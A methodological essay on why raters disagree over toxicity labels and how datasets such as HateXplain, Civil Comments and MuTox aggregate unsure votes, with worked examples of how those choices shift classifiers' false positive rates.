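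*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* used the highlights in HateXplain this way on the 405 of 950 disputed test-set posts where raters split between "hateful" and "offensive", with no votes for "normal". The average overlap between two raters' highlights did not differ significantly between pairs who chose different labels (0.586) and pairs who agreed (0.568; p = 0.770). Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

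If raters disagreed because one of them had overlooked the offending passage, pairs with different labels should overlap less than pairs with the same label. They did not overlap significantly less (p = 0.770), which is evidence against this kind of carelessness but does not prove that the two averages are equal.

Instead of skimming for slurs, a rater may have read the whole post but misunderstood the difference between the two labels, which would be a fault in the instructions. The study had three raters per post and no information about their backgrounds, so its data can't show whether a disagreement came from personal thresholds or cultural ones, or rule out that a particular two-to-one split was a mistake.

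The result also doesn't cover disagreements over whether a post is toxic, because the study left out posts with any "normal" vote. Someone who finds a post harmless has no offensive words to highlight. Builders of a toxicity dataset could avoid this problem by asking every rater, whatever their answer, to highlight the words closest to being toxic.

Raters need precise instructions on which words to highlight. When Pachinger and colleagues asked raters to mark the target of each insult, Krippendorff's alpha was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. But when the researchers checked 30 passages that three raters had marked and two had not, 29 were targets. Many comments mentioned the target several times, and some raters marked the first mention while others marked the one nearest the insult, so overlap can be low even when raters agree on the target.

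### Compare groups of raters

If raters stick to their answers and highlight the same words, their backgrounds may explain the disagreement. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters label the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, with five raters from each pool per comment. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither.

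On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment as toxic were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The African American pool was more likely than the control pool to see a threat and slightly less likely to see an insult.

The differences on individual comments were larger and went in both directions. For 12.4% of comments, the average ratings of the African American and control pools were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. The share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. Of the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those where the averages matched.

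Some of these gaps are due to chance. If raters of every identity were equally likely to call a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", which are two points apart on this scale, two pools of five raters would still differ by at least a point 11% of the time. Most comments are less divisive than that, so chance probably doesn't explain the full 12.4%. Comparing two pools drawn from the same group would show how much chance explains.

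Goyal and colleagues' examples suggest two ways a rater's background matters. One comment says of a suspect that "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". Every control rater called it toxic, and no African American rater did. The writer seems to be mocking a double standard, and the control raters may have missed the sarcasm. Another comment pointedly remarks that a news story didn't mention that the killer was black and the victims were white. All the African American raters called it toxic, and none of the control raters did. The control raters may have missed the insinuation, or seen it and thought it acceptable.

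Builders can tell these possibilities apart by showing the control raters a short explanation and asking them to rate the item again. If the raters change their answer, they lacked knowledge, and the item needs raters who have it. If they understand the explanation but keep their answer, the groups have different standards, and someone has to decide which standard the label should follow.

Raters' politics are worth checking as well as their ethnicity and sexuality. In the Reddit study by Madhyastha and colleagues, the gap between right-leaning raters and the others was far wider than any average gap between Goyal and colleagues' pools, while raters under and over 30 did not differ significantly. Language may matter too. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran's *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* cites research in which people perceived offensive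 phrases as weaker in their second language. Most of the students who relabelled the Wikipedia comments came from Eastern Europe and were presumably working in a second language.

### Reread the policy

By this stage the builder should know what the raters disagree about and can check whether the policy covers it. A typical sign of a gap in the policy is that raters describe the comment the same way but apply different rules to it.

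Twelve of the 60 split comments that Pachinger and colleagues examined were hostile to something other than a person. One told another Wikipedia editor that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". This comment is clear without more context, but raters need to know whether insulting someone's work counts as insulting them, which the guidelines could explain in one sentence. Five of the 60 contained toxic language inside a quotation, which a rule could also cover.

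Chen and Zhang tested whether such rules help. Small groups of crowd workers discussed comments they had rated differently and proposed guidelines, such as "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New raters then used five of these guidelines. Disagreement fell by 11.2% on the five most disputed comments but did not change significantly across all 50. Another guideline was that condescending statements are likely to be toxic, which probably left raters disagreeing about what counts as condescending. A builder should test a new rule with raters who did not help write it, and on more items than the one that prompted it.

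Many labeling disputes would remain even under a better policy. Jigsaw's labels and the students' labels were based on different definitions of toxicity, and 155 comments were labeled toxic in Jigsaw's data but neither toxic nor vulgar by the students. Pachinger and colleagues reviewed 50 of these comments. The difference in definitions explained eight of the disagreements, while 26 of the comments were open to interpretation, including some with unfamiliar slang or too little context.

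The policy can also make an open question irrelevant. For example, a rule against all profanity would apply to the "You fuckers" clip whatever its context. Rereading the rules to check for this takes little effort and is worth doing before paying anyone to look for context.

### A reclaimed slur and a quoted insult

Two English clips from MuTox show how the steps work together. Nobody has run the whole procedure on them, so some of the outcomes here are predictions.

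In the first clip a speaker says, "He is your below average n\*\*\*a. So what you need to do", and the recording breaks off. Bell and colleagues labelled it "cannot say" because they couldn't tell whether the slur was reclaimed. The obvious first step is to play more of the recording, since the next sentence might show whether the speaker is talking about a friend. Asking the same raters again would probably change nothing, because they already agreed they couldn't tell. Having them highlight the unclear part wouldn't help either, because everyone would mark the same word.

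African American raters might recognise a familiar way of talking, but they would be judging the speaker's identity by voice. Bell and colleagues discouraged this, and a builder would have to decide whether to allow it. The policy also needs a rule on reclaimed slurs, because knowing who is speaking settles the label only if the rules treat speakers differently. Even with such a rule, "below average" belittles the man whoever says it. If the builder has neither a longer recording nor reliable information about the speaker, the label should stay "cannot say".

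The second clip is the remark "you just gotta stop being gay and God will be okay with you", which the raters labelled "toxic" although the speaker may have been imitating other people. The surrounding audio again offers the best chance of finding out, since a phrase such as "they always tell me" just before the clip would show that it was an imitation. Asking the same raters to label the clip again would be more useful here than for the first clip, because it would distinguish a rater who is unsure, and hears sincerity one week and mockery the next, from one who hears mockery both times and has a settled view that others may not share.

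Comparing ratings from different groups may also help explain why an item is unclear. A sarcastic version of "Love your neighbor" that makes an exception for gay neighbours was one of the comments that most divided Goyal and colleagues' rater pools. Four of the five control raters called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. Gay listeners may similarly find it easier to recognise an imitation in the clip.

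The final label still depends on whether the policy exempts people who repeat toxic words to criticise them. If it doesn't, the clip is toxic and nobody needs the rest of the recording. If it does, the label depends on the missing audio, and without that audio "cannot say" would be more accurate than the "toxic" label the clip received.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

An item may be unclear for more than one of these reasons. Chen and Zhang's workflow deals with ambiguity first, because earlier research found that discussion often fails when raters lack context.

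| Cause | What points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Raters lack context that exists | Answers converge when raters see the surrounding material | More context |
| The deciding fact is unavailable | Raters still agree that they can't tell after seeing everything there is | Leave unclear, as "cannot say" |
| Individual raters are unsure | Several raters change their own answers on a repeat | More raters, and a finer scale if the item is borderline |
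| A rater slipped or skimmed | The rater corrects the answer on a second reading, or highlighted the wrong passage | More raters, after a careful rereading |
| Some raters lack background knowledge | Groups differ, and an explanation changes minds | More raters who have that knowledge |
| The rules don't cover the case | Raters describe the item alike but apply different rules | A clearer policy |
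| Raters have different standards | Answers stay the same after context, repeats and explanations | A clearer policy if the labels must follow one; otherwise leave unclear and keep every vote |

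## Turning votes into labels

After builders have used context and a clearer policy to settle what disputes they can, each item still has several votes. Most developers want one label per item, so they need an aggregation rule to turn the votes into a label or score. When some raters are unsure, the choice of rule can decide whether a comment counts as toxic.

### One comment under six rules

Suppose ten raters judge a comment, and four answer "toxic", three "hard to say" and three "not toxic". These counts are T, U and N, and their total is n. The table uses a cut-off of 0.5 wherever a rule needs one.

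| Rule | Formula | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The answer with more than n/2 votes | No answer has more than 5 | None ("no consensus") |
| Plurality | The answer with the most votes | "Toxic", with 4 | Toxic |
| Toxic share of all votes | T / n | 4/10 = 0.40 | Not toxic |
| Toxic share of decided votes | T / (T + N) | 4/7 = 0.57 | Toxic |
| Half credit for unsure votes | (T + 0.5U) / n | 5.5/10 = 0.55 | Toxic |
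| Exclusion | Drop the item if, say, no answer has a majority | Dropped | None |

The plurality label is fragile here. If one of the four "toxic" raters had answered "hard to say" or "not toxic" instead, that answer would have become the label.

Researchers often write "majority vote" when they mean plurality. For example, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) define "hard aggregation" as taking the most common answer and also call it a majority vote. With three raters, the two rules agree because any answer chosen by two raters has more than half the votes. They can differ with ten raters and three possible answers.

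Under either rule, an unsure answer rarely becomes the final label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) relabelled 100 posts from each of three toxicity datasets, with three to five raters per post and "undecided" as an option. It asked for three labels per post, each based on a different reading of "offensive". In each dataset, under every reading, "undecided" won on at most 3 of the 100 posts.

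Builders also need to decide how to label a comment when exactly half of its raters call it toxic. This matters a great deal in Civil Comments, where Arhin and colleagues found that 66% of the comments have exactly four ratings. If 40% of the public would call a comment toxic and four randomly chosen people rate it, the comment has a 52% chance of being labeled toxic when the rule is "at least half" (two or more votes), but only an 18% chance when the rule is "more than half" (three or more).

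Published figures for the share of toxic comments in Civil Comments also differ. Borkan and colleagues report that 8% of the 1.8 million comments are toxic, while Arhin and colleagues, who counted scores of 0.5 and above, report 6.7%, a difference of about 24,000 comments. Different handling of ties might explain some of this gap, though neither group discusses it.

Other rules suit answers that form a scale. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* collected five ratings per comment, from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic", and summarised them by the highest rating and by the median. For the ten votes above, the highest answer is "toxic". The median is "hard to say", if that answer belongs between the other two. The highest rating suits a platform that wants to catch anything a reader might find toxic, but it tends to rise as raters are added, because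 a larger group is more likely to include someone who objects.

### What an unsure vote is worth

The three share-based rules in the table are versions of one formula, (T + wU) / n, where w is the fraction of each unsure vote that counts as toxic. Setting w to 0 gives the toxic share of all votes, and setting it to 0.5 gives half credit. Setting it to T / (T + N), or 4/7 in the example, gives the toxic share of decided votes. Choosing a rule therefore means guessing how the unsure raters would have voted if they could have decided.

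Setting w to 0 assumes that the unsure raters would all have said "not toxic". This is reasonable if the builder wants to know whether at least half of readers would call a comment toxic, since an unsure reader would not. It makes less sense if the raters were unsure because a recording cut off before the important word.

Counting only decided votes assumes that the unsure raters would have split like everyone else. That may be fair when they were unsure for a reason unrelated to toxicity, such as background noise. But the score doesn't show how many raters were unsure. A comment with one "toxic" vote and nine "hard to say" votes scores 1.0, the same as a comment that all ten raters called toxic. Counting each "hard to say" vote as half a "toxic" vote gives 0.55, which is closer to what the raters expressed.

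At a cut-off of 0.5, half credit and the decided share produce the same label, because both label a comment toxic when T is at least as large as N (provided at least one rater voted toxic or non-toxic). At other cut-offs they can differ. At 0.7, the comment with one toxic and nine unsure votes is toxic by its decided share but non-toxic with half credit. A builder who only needs a yes-or-no label at 0.5 can use either method, and the more important choice is whether to count unsure votes as "not toxic".

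Averaging numerical codes adds further assumptions. Goyal and colleagues coded "very toxic" as −2, "toxic" as −1, "unsure" as 0 and "not toxic" as 1. If four of ten raters judge a comment toxic, three are unsure and three say "not toxic", the average is −0.1 if the four chose "toxic" and −0.5 if they chose "very toxic". An average of 0 could mean that all ten raters were unsure, or that five said "toxic" and five "not toxic". The separate code for "unsure" is therefore useful only to someone who can see the individual votes.

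A builder can also avoid guessing how unsure raters would have voted by checking whether their votes could change the label. If all three unsure raters in the example had said "not toxic", the toxic share would be 0.40, and if all three had said "toxic", it would be 0.70. The cut-off of 0.5 lies between these figures, so the item should count as unclear. With six toxic votes, three unsure and one non-toxic, the share would be between 0.6 and 0.9, so the item would be toxic either way. This test is simple and would work well for a form with an unsure option, but it does not detect confident disagreement, such as five toxic votes against five non-toxic ones. The builder needs a separate rule for close results.

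### How Civil Comments counts "Hard to Say"

The four Civil Comments answers are still in use. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives them as options to language models that act as automatic raters, with "Hard to say" listed between "Not toxic" and "Toxic". The question of how to count that answer therefore applies to new datasets as well as old ones.

Borkan and colleagues list the answers but do not explain how they turned "Hard to Say" into a score. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, describes its copy of the data as an exact replica of the competition release and defines toxicity as the fraction of annotators who assigned that attribute to the comment. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives the same formula, positive annotations divided by the number of annotators. Under this formula, a "Hard to Say" answer lowers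 the score as much as "Not Toxic" does, because it adds to the number of annotators but not to the positive annotations.

The ten votes in the example would therefore have a score of 0.40. Four toxic votes and six non-toxic ones would have the same score, as would four toxic votes and six "Hard to Say" votes, even though nobody in that last case called the comment non-toxic. All three comments would be labelled non-toxic at the usual cut-off, and flagging any of them would count as a false positive.

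Users of the data cannot undo this. Guerdan and colleagues report that they could recover only three groups of answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", and a group combining "Not Toxic" and "Hard to Say". Consistent with this, the TensorFlow documentation lists separate columns for toxicity and severe toxicity, but none for unsure answers.

Individual votes probably don't help either. Jigsaw also released the separate annotations of almost 9,000 raters, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, but *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes the labels as binary, with 0 for "Not Toxic or Unsure" and 1 for "Toxic or Very Toxic". This description agrees with Guerdan and colleagues' account. It is weaker evidence, though, because the same sentence contains the original four-point scale, apparently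 left over from an earlier draft.

The release merges the answers, so nobody can calculate from it how many labels would change under another rule. Guerdan and colleagues instead assumed that some raters who had answered "Not Toxic" or "Hard to Say" would also have accepted "Toxic" as reasonable, and varied the proportion. Raising it from 0 to 5% doubled the estimated share of toxic comments at a cut-off of 0.5. The true proportion could be higher or lower than 5%, but the result shows that the dataset's toxicity rate depends heavily on what those raters meant.

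One more column would have kept the answers separate. Jigsaw kept them separate in a later project, in which raters marked about 50,000 of the comments as explicitly offensive, implicitly offensive, not offensive or "not sure". TensorFlow's version of that data has a column for each answer, including "not sure", although its documentation warns of a possible quality problem in this part of the data.

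### Leaving unclear items out

Some builders leave unclear items out instead of labeling them. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three raters label each of 20,148 posts and used the majority label. On 919 posts (4.6%), each rater chose a different class. Mathew and colleagues called these posts "undecided" and left them out of their analysis. This excluded a larger share of posts from the social network Gab (6.0%) than from Twitter (2.7%), which slightly changed the mix of sources.

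Each "undecided" post had one vote for "hateful", one for "offensive" and one for "normal". The label means that the raters disagreed, not that any of them was unsure, since the form had no "undecided" option. Mathew and colleagues merge hateful and offensive posts into a single toxic class when they test classifiers for bias. If they had merged the answers before counting the votes, all 919 posts would have had a two-to-one toxic majority.

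Arhin and colleagues seem to have counted HateXplain's undecided posts as offensive. They report 12,334 offensive posts, which is the sum of the dataset's 5,935 hateful, 5,480 offensive and 919 undecided posts. Another study leaves the undecided posts out, which lowers the toxic share of the dataset from 61% to 59%.

When a rating form has several grades of toxicity, the label can depend on whether builders merge the grades before or after the vote. If three raters answer "very toxic", three "toxic" and four "not toxic", the plurality label is "not toxic", even though six of the ten consider the comment toxic. Builders who want a yes-or-no label should merge the grades first.

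The evidence that MuTox excluded its "cannot say" clips is indirect. Costa-jussà and colleagues collected 20,000 English clips, of which 547 had that label. Their English training, development and test sets total 19,453 clips (13,617 + 973 + 1,945 + 2,918), which is exactly 20,000 minus 547.

The Spanish figures fit almost as well if we use the test set size from the table of results, 2,941 clips. The list of dataset sizes gives 2,918, the same as for the English test set. With the larger number, the Spanish sets add up to 19,608 clips, one fewer than the 19,609 that would remain without the 391 labelled "cannot say". Costa-jussà and colleagues do not mention dropping these clips, but the totals suggest that they almost certainly did.

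The clips that Bell and colleagues later relabelled appear to come from the clips that remained. They relabelled 1,954 clips, which matches the total of 973 English and 981 Spanish clips in one of the development sets, although they call their material the test partitions. If the match is not a coincidence, the original "cannot say" clips had already been removed when the second group of raters began.

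These raters nevertheless ended with 48 unclear clips, or 2.5% of the total. In the original project, "cannot say" made up 2.3% of the 40,000 English and Spanish clips. So the second group found unclear clips at about the same rate as the first, even though the first group's unclear clips had already been removed. If the other English and Spanish sets are similar, roughly 960 unclear clips remain in the dataset, about as many as Costa-jussà and colleagues removed.

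The second group had different instructions and discussed its disagreements, so the original raters did not necessarily make 48 mistakes. But dropping the items that one group of raters marks as unclear evidently does not leave a set that another group will find clear. Builders who exclude items should describe the rest as "items that our raters labelled" rather than as unambiguous.

The number of raters also affects how many items an exclusion rule removes. Arhin and colleagues found that two raters agreed on 81 of 100 HateXplain posts, while five were unanimous on only 56. Keeping only unanimous posts would therefore remove 19 posts with two raters and 44 with five.

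### How many raters are behind a share

Arhin and colleagues illustrate the problem with recording only the share of raters who called a comment toxic. If one of three raters calls a comment toxic, its score is 0.33. If 100 of 1,000 raters call another comment toxic, its score is 0.10. The first score is more than three times as high, but with only three raters it could easily be due to chance.

If the raters are a random sample, one vote in three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the share of people who would vote the same way, so we learn almost nothing about the comment. For 100 votes in 1,000, the interval is 8% to 12%.

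Small groups also limit which scores are possible. Three raters can produce only 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and four only multiples of 0.25. At a cut-off of 0.3, a comment with three raters needs one toxic vote to be labelled toxic, but a comment with four raters needs two.

This is a practical problem in Civil Comments, where the number of raters per comment ranges from 3 to 4,936. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* describes using ten annotators per comment, and more than 100 for some, to make the ratings accurate. But Arhin and colleagues found that most comments had far fewer than ten.

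Comments that received extra raters were more often toxic. By Arhin and colleagues' figures, 0.3% of the comments with four raters are toxic, compared with 11% of those with five to ten and 71% of those with more than ten. Jigsaw presumably sent comments that looked toxic or disputed to more people. A researcher who keeps only comments with more than ten raters, to get reliable vote shares, would have a small and mostly toxic sample that does not resemble the forums it came from.

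The number of raters is almost as important as the score. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists a column for this number, but TensorFlow's standard version doesn't include one, so its users cannot tell whether a score of 0.5 comes from two raters out of four or 500 out of 1,000.

Relying on a single rater is even worse. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, for 30% of items, the decision based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population of raters. The simulated raters disagreed often, so the figure would be lower for a dataset in which most comments are plainly harmless.

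### What a dataset should publish

Builders should publish every individual vote, with a code in place of each rater's name, so that users can compute shares or labels themselves. The votes cannot be recovered from a label. For Jigsaw's older collection of Wikipedia comments, TensorFlow provides only a 0 or 1 for whether most annotators called the comment toxic. Six votes out of ten therefore look the same as ten out of ten, and developers cannot build soft labels from that version.

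Rater codes also let researchers check how many posts each person voted on. Arhin and colleagues found that one person had voted on 5,730 HateXplain posts, or 28% of the dataset. If that rater has an unusual idea of what is offensive, a classifier may learn it.

Unsure answers need their own value, which should not be 0 if 0 also means "not toxic". Skipped answers need another value, because skipping an item doesn't necessarily mean the rater was unsure. Items without a settled label should stay in the file, marked with the reason, so researchers can include them, drop them or give them to new raters.

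Dataset builders should describe the aggregation rule in enough detail for a stranger to reproduce every label. For the ten-vote comment, they would have to state whether unsure votes count in the total, what the cut-off is, and how they label a score that falls exactly on it. If the form has several grades of toxicity, they should also state whether they merged the grades before or after counting.

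Dataset builders who cannot release individual votes, for example because raters might be identifiable from their answers, can still publish T, U and N for each item. Those three numbers are enough to apply any rule in the table, and would have settled how "Hard to Say" affects Civil Comments.

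## Measuring false positives when some items have no settled label

Anyone who tests a classifier on a dataset that keeps its unclear items has to decide how to count flags on those items. This decision can raise the reported false positive rate (FPR) by half, even though the classifier flags the same items.

### Flag rates and false positive rates

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic items that the classifier flags, so calculating it requires true labels. The flag rate is the share of all items in a set that the classifier flags. It requires no labels, so a tester can calculate it even when every item is unclear.

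The flag rate on unclear items can differ widely from the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose a classifier flags 25 of 50 unclear items, or 50%. If the 25 flagged items are toxic and the other 25 are harmless, the FPR on these items is 0%. If the flagged items are harmless and the others are toxic, it is 100%. A tester who reports the 50% as an FPR has assumed that all 50 items are non-toxic.

A classifier with a flag rate of 0% makes no false positives, whatever the true labels are, but it also misses every toxic item in the set. The rate doesn't distinguish a classifier that recognises jokes and quotations from one that hardly ever flags anything.

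### One classifier under three conventions

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 items, the classifier flags 120 of the 150 toxic items, 40 of the 800 non-toxic items and 25 of the 50 unclear ones.

| Unclear items | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 40/800 = 5.0% | 120/150 = 80.0% | 120/160 = 75.0% |
| Counted as non-toxic | 65/850 = 7.6% | 120/150 = 80.0% | 120/185 = 64.9% |
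| Counted as toxic | 40/800 = 5.0% | 145/200 = 72.5% | 145/185 = 78.4% |

When the unclear items count as non-toxic, they make up 6% of the non-toxic items but 38% of the false positives. Counting them as toxic leaves the FPR at 5.0% and improves precision, because the 25 unclear items that the classifier flagged become correct detections. Only recall gets worse, because the 25 it did not flag become misses.

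Counting unclear items as non-toxic makes sense for a publisher who wants to leave a comment up unless it is clearly toxic. The 7.6% is then useful, but "share of items not shown to be toxic that the classifier flags" would describe it better than "false positive rate". Leaving unclear items out gives a rate that covers only the settled items.

The convention can also change which classifier looks better. Suppose a second classifier flags 48 of the 800 non-toxic items but only 5 of the unclear ones. Its FPR is 6.0% if the unclear items are excluded, worse than the first classifier's 5.0%, but 6.2% if they are counted as non-toxic, better than the first classifier's 7.6%. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in a related setting where some positive items are labelled and all other items are unlabelled, treating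 every unlabelled item as negative can lead a developer to select the wrong model.

### The conventions on real data

The effect can be much larger than in the invented example. Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, tested a hate speech detector that combines a language model with a vocabulary of derogatory terms. Three annotators answered "Yes", "Unsure" or "No" for each tweet. The researchers then scored the same output against four versions of the labels, which differ in how they treat borderline texts, meaning those with at least one "Unsure" or any disagreement. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, the English results were:

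| Borderline texts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Labelled by the way the annotators leaned | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Counted as not hateful | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Counted as hateful | 0.98 | 0.78 |

The paper seems to have swapped its written rules for the last two versions, but recall distinguishes them. Counting borderline texts as not hateful leaves the set of hateful texts unchanged, so recall should stay at 0.90, as it does in the third row.

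Liartis and colleagues do not give the flag rate on borderline texts, but it can be estimated from these figures at roughly 70%. For every 100 unanimously hateful texts that the system flagged, a precision of 0.97 means it also flagged about 3 unanimously harmless ones. A precision of 0.47 means about 113 wrong flags, so the other 110 or so were on borderline texts. The 100 correct flags are 90% of the unanimously hateful texts, so there were about 111 of those. In the last row, the 210 flags on hateful or borderline texts are 78% of about 269, which leaves about 158 borderline texts, of which the system flagged about 110.

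Liartis and colleagues conclude that their system is sensitive to borderline language without over-flagging, because it also performs well on the second version of the labels, which is their main standard. This depends on treating the annotators' leaning as the right answer for a disputed tweet. Someone who would leave disputed tweets up would consider 53% of the system's flags wrong. In French, precision fell only to 0.78 when borderline texts counted as not hateful. By the same calculation, the system flagged about 25 borderline French texts for every 100 unanimously hateful ones.

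Sometimes a cut-off determines how unclear items are counted. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes classifiers for Polish text that learn to predict the share of annotators who put a text in a harmful category. In testing, a text belongs to the category only if at least 60% of annotators put it there, but the classifiers flag it if the predicted share is at least 50%. If 55% of annotators consider a text hateful and a classifier predicts exactly 55%, this correct prediction counts as a false positive.

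A dataset's label column may also count unclear items as non-toxic. A copy of the MuTox documentation on DagsHub, a site for sharing datasets, describes a label column that contains 1 if the answer to the toxicity question was "Yes" and 0 otherwise. Any "cannot say" clip in the file would therefore have the same label as a harmless one. If all 547 such English clips were added to the 16,210 non-toxic ones, a classifier with a 5% FPR on the clear clips and a 50% flag rate on the unclear ones would have a reported FPR of 6.5%. Users can avoid this by using the original answers, which are in a separate column.

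### Bounds when the true labels are unknown

Instead of choosing a convention, a tester can calculate the lowest and highest FPR that any labelling of the unclear items would produce. In the invented test set, let x be the number of flagged unclear items that are truly non-toxic, and y the number of unflagged ones that are. Each is between 0 and 25, and

FPR = (40 + x) / (800 + x + y).

Raising y increases only the denominator, so it lowers the FPR. Raising x adds one to both parts of the fraction, which increases any fraction below 1. The lowest value therefore has x = 0 and y = 25, and the highest has x = 25 and y = 0:

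- lowest: 40 / (800 + 25) = 40/825 = 4.8%
- highest: (40 + 25) / (800 + 25) = 65/825 = 7.9%

If the classifier flags F of N non-toxic items and V of U unclear ones, the false positive rate lies between F / (N + U − V) and (F + V) / (N + V).

The usual conventions give an FPR between these extremes. Leaving the unclear items out gives 5.0%, slightly above the minimum, and counting them all as non-toxic gives 7.6%, slightly below the maximum. The same reasoning puts recall between 120/175 = 68.6% and 145/175 = 82.9%. FPR is lowest and recall is highest when the classifier is right about every unclear item, and the reverse is true when it is wrong about all of them.

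The bounds narrow if the tester knows from other evidence how many of the unclear items are toxic, even without knowing which ones. Suppose 20 of the 50 are toxic and 30 are non-toxic. At most 25 of those 30 can be unflagged, so at least 5 must be flagged. The FPR then lies between 45/830 = 5.4% and 65/830 = 7.8%.

Claesen and colleagues also assume that the hidden toxic items score like the known ones. With 80% recall on the known toxic items, the classifier would have flagged 16 of the 20 hidden ones. The other 9 flags would be false positives, for an FPR of 49/830, or 5.9%. Their full method uses a confidence band around recall, so it produces a range. The assumption holds if the known positives are a random sample of all positives, and Claesen and colleagues note that it fails if the selection of items for labelling is biased. It is probably wrong for toxicity, where raters could not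 settle these items because they differ from plain insults.

If the dataset's builders kept the votes, a tester can instead split each unclear item between the two classes. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for an ideal classifier, counting each flagged item as a false positive in proportion to its non-toxic share. If every unclear item in the example is 0.4 toxic, the formula gives a false positive rate of (40 + 25 × 0.6) / (800 + 50 × 0.6), or 6.6%.

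The bounds account for missing labels but not for sampling error. Even without any unclear items, the rate estimated from 40 flags among 800 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.7%. The bounds also assume that each item has a true label that someone could discover. For items on which confident raters disagree, the bounds are better understood as the range of results that different ways of settling the disagreement would produce.

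### Items that mention a group

Classifiers often learn to associate the names of frequently attacked groups with toxicity, so researchers compare the FPR on items that mention a group with the FPR on the rest. Unclear items can distort this comparison more than the overall figure. Here is the same invented test set, split in two:

| | Mention a group | The rest | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
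| Non-toxic items flagged | 8 of 100 | 32 of 700 | |
| Unclear items flagged | 12 of 20 | 13 of 30 | |
| FPR, unclear left out | 8.0% | 4.6% | 3.4 |
| FPR, unclear counted as non-toxic | 20/120 = 16.7% | 45/730 = 6.2% | 10.5 |
| Bounds on the FPR | 7.4% to 17.9% | 4.5% to 6.3% | 1.1 to 13.4 |

The gap triples when the unclear items count as non-toxic, partly because the classifier flags 60% of the unclear items that mention a group and 43% of the others. But most of the increase occurs because unclear items are more common among items that mention a group, where they make up 17% of the enlarged non-toxic class, compared with 4% among the rest. If the classifier flagged half of the unclear items in each set, the gap would still be 8.6 points.

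In this example, the FPR is at least 1.1 points higher for items that mention a group, whichever way the unclear items are labelled. A tester could report that the FPR is higher for these items in this dataset without settling the unclear ones, but could not extend the finding to other data. With only 100 clear non-toxic items that mention a group, the 95% interval for the 3.4-point gap runs from about −2 to 9, which includes zero.

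### A comparison of four classifiers on speech

Bell and colleagues relabelled the MuTox clips to find out whether a classifier that hears speech makes fewer false positives than one that reads a transcript. Tone of voice might, for example, show that a remark about gay people is friendly. They compared four classifiers:

- ETOX looks for words from a list of toxic terms, which covers 200 languages, in an automatic transcript.
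- Detoxify is a neural network trained on written comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments. It also reads the transcript.
- MuTox is a neural network trained on both speech and text. It receives the audio and the transcript.
- MuTox-ASR is similar and has the same kind of training, but it receives only the transcript. ASR stands for automatic speech recognition.

The comparison between MuTox and MuTox-ASR is the most informative because they differ mainly in whether the classifier receives the clip's audio.

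A word list either finds a match or does not, so ETOX has no threshold to adjust. Bell and colleagues therefore set the thresholds of the other three, separately for English and Spanish, so that their precision on validation data (a part of the dataset kept for such adjustments) matched that of ETOX. They then measured the FPR on clips with and without a group mention, and on the 48 clips labelled "cannot say" or "no consensus". They plot the rates without printing the values, but describe the pattern:

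| Classifier | FPR overall | FPR when a clip mentions a group | Flags on unclear clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETOX | High | Higher | Some, at a higher rate when a group is mentioned |
| Detoxify | Low | Lower | None |
| MuTox-ASR | High | Higher | Some, at a higher rate when a group is mentioned |
| MuTox | Low | Lower | None |

The results for particular groups were less consistent. Compared with clips that mentioned no group, MuTox-ASR had a higher FPR on clips that mentioned women, while MuTox had a lower FPR on clips that mentioned women or men. Both had a higher FPR on clips that mentioned Black people and an even higher one on clips that mentioned White people, which Bell and colleagues did not expect. On clips that mentioned Muslims, MuTox-ASR's FPR was higher and MuTox's was 0%.

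Transcription errors might have explained the text classifiers' problems, since 21% of the transcripts contained them. To test this, Bell and colleagues reran the text classifiers on corrected transcripts. F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, improved as expected, but the false positive rate on clips that mention groups barely changed. Bell and colleagues conclude that developers would reduce bias more by improving the classifiers than by improving transcription, although this might not hold for languages where speech recognition is less accurate.

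They also conclude that access to speech reduces bias, particularly on ambiguous clips. They suggest that a classifier trained on speech but tested without it relies on group mentions as a shortcut.

### How far the results support that conclusion

With only 48 unclear clips, the 0% flag rate is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% (a one-sided 95% limit). If the classifier's true flag rate is p, the chance that it flags none of the 48 is (1 − p)^48, which is 5% when p is 6.05%. The limits are looser once the clips are split by whether they mention a group. If only 12 of the 48 mentioned a group, zero flags among those 12 would be compatible with a rate of up to 22%.

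The difference between MuTox and MuTox-ASR on these clips could still be real. Both classifiers judged the same clips, so a tester can count those that only one of them flagged. If MuTox-ASR flagged six and MuTox none, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Six clips would be a flag rate of 12.5%. MuTox-ASR may well have flagged more than six, since Bell and colleagues plot the rates for unclear clips on an axis that reaches 30%, but they do not give the count, and they ran no significance tests on any of their comparisons.

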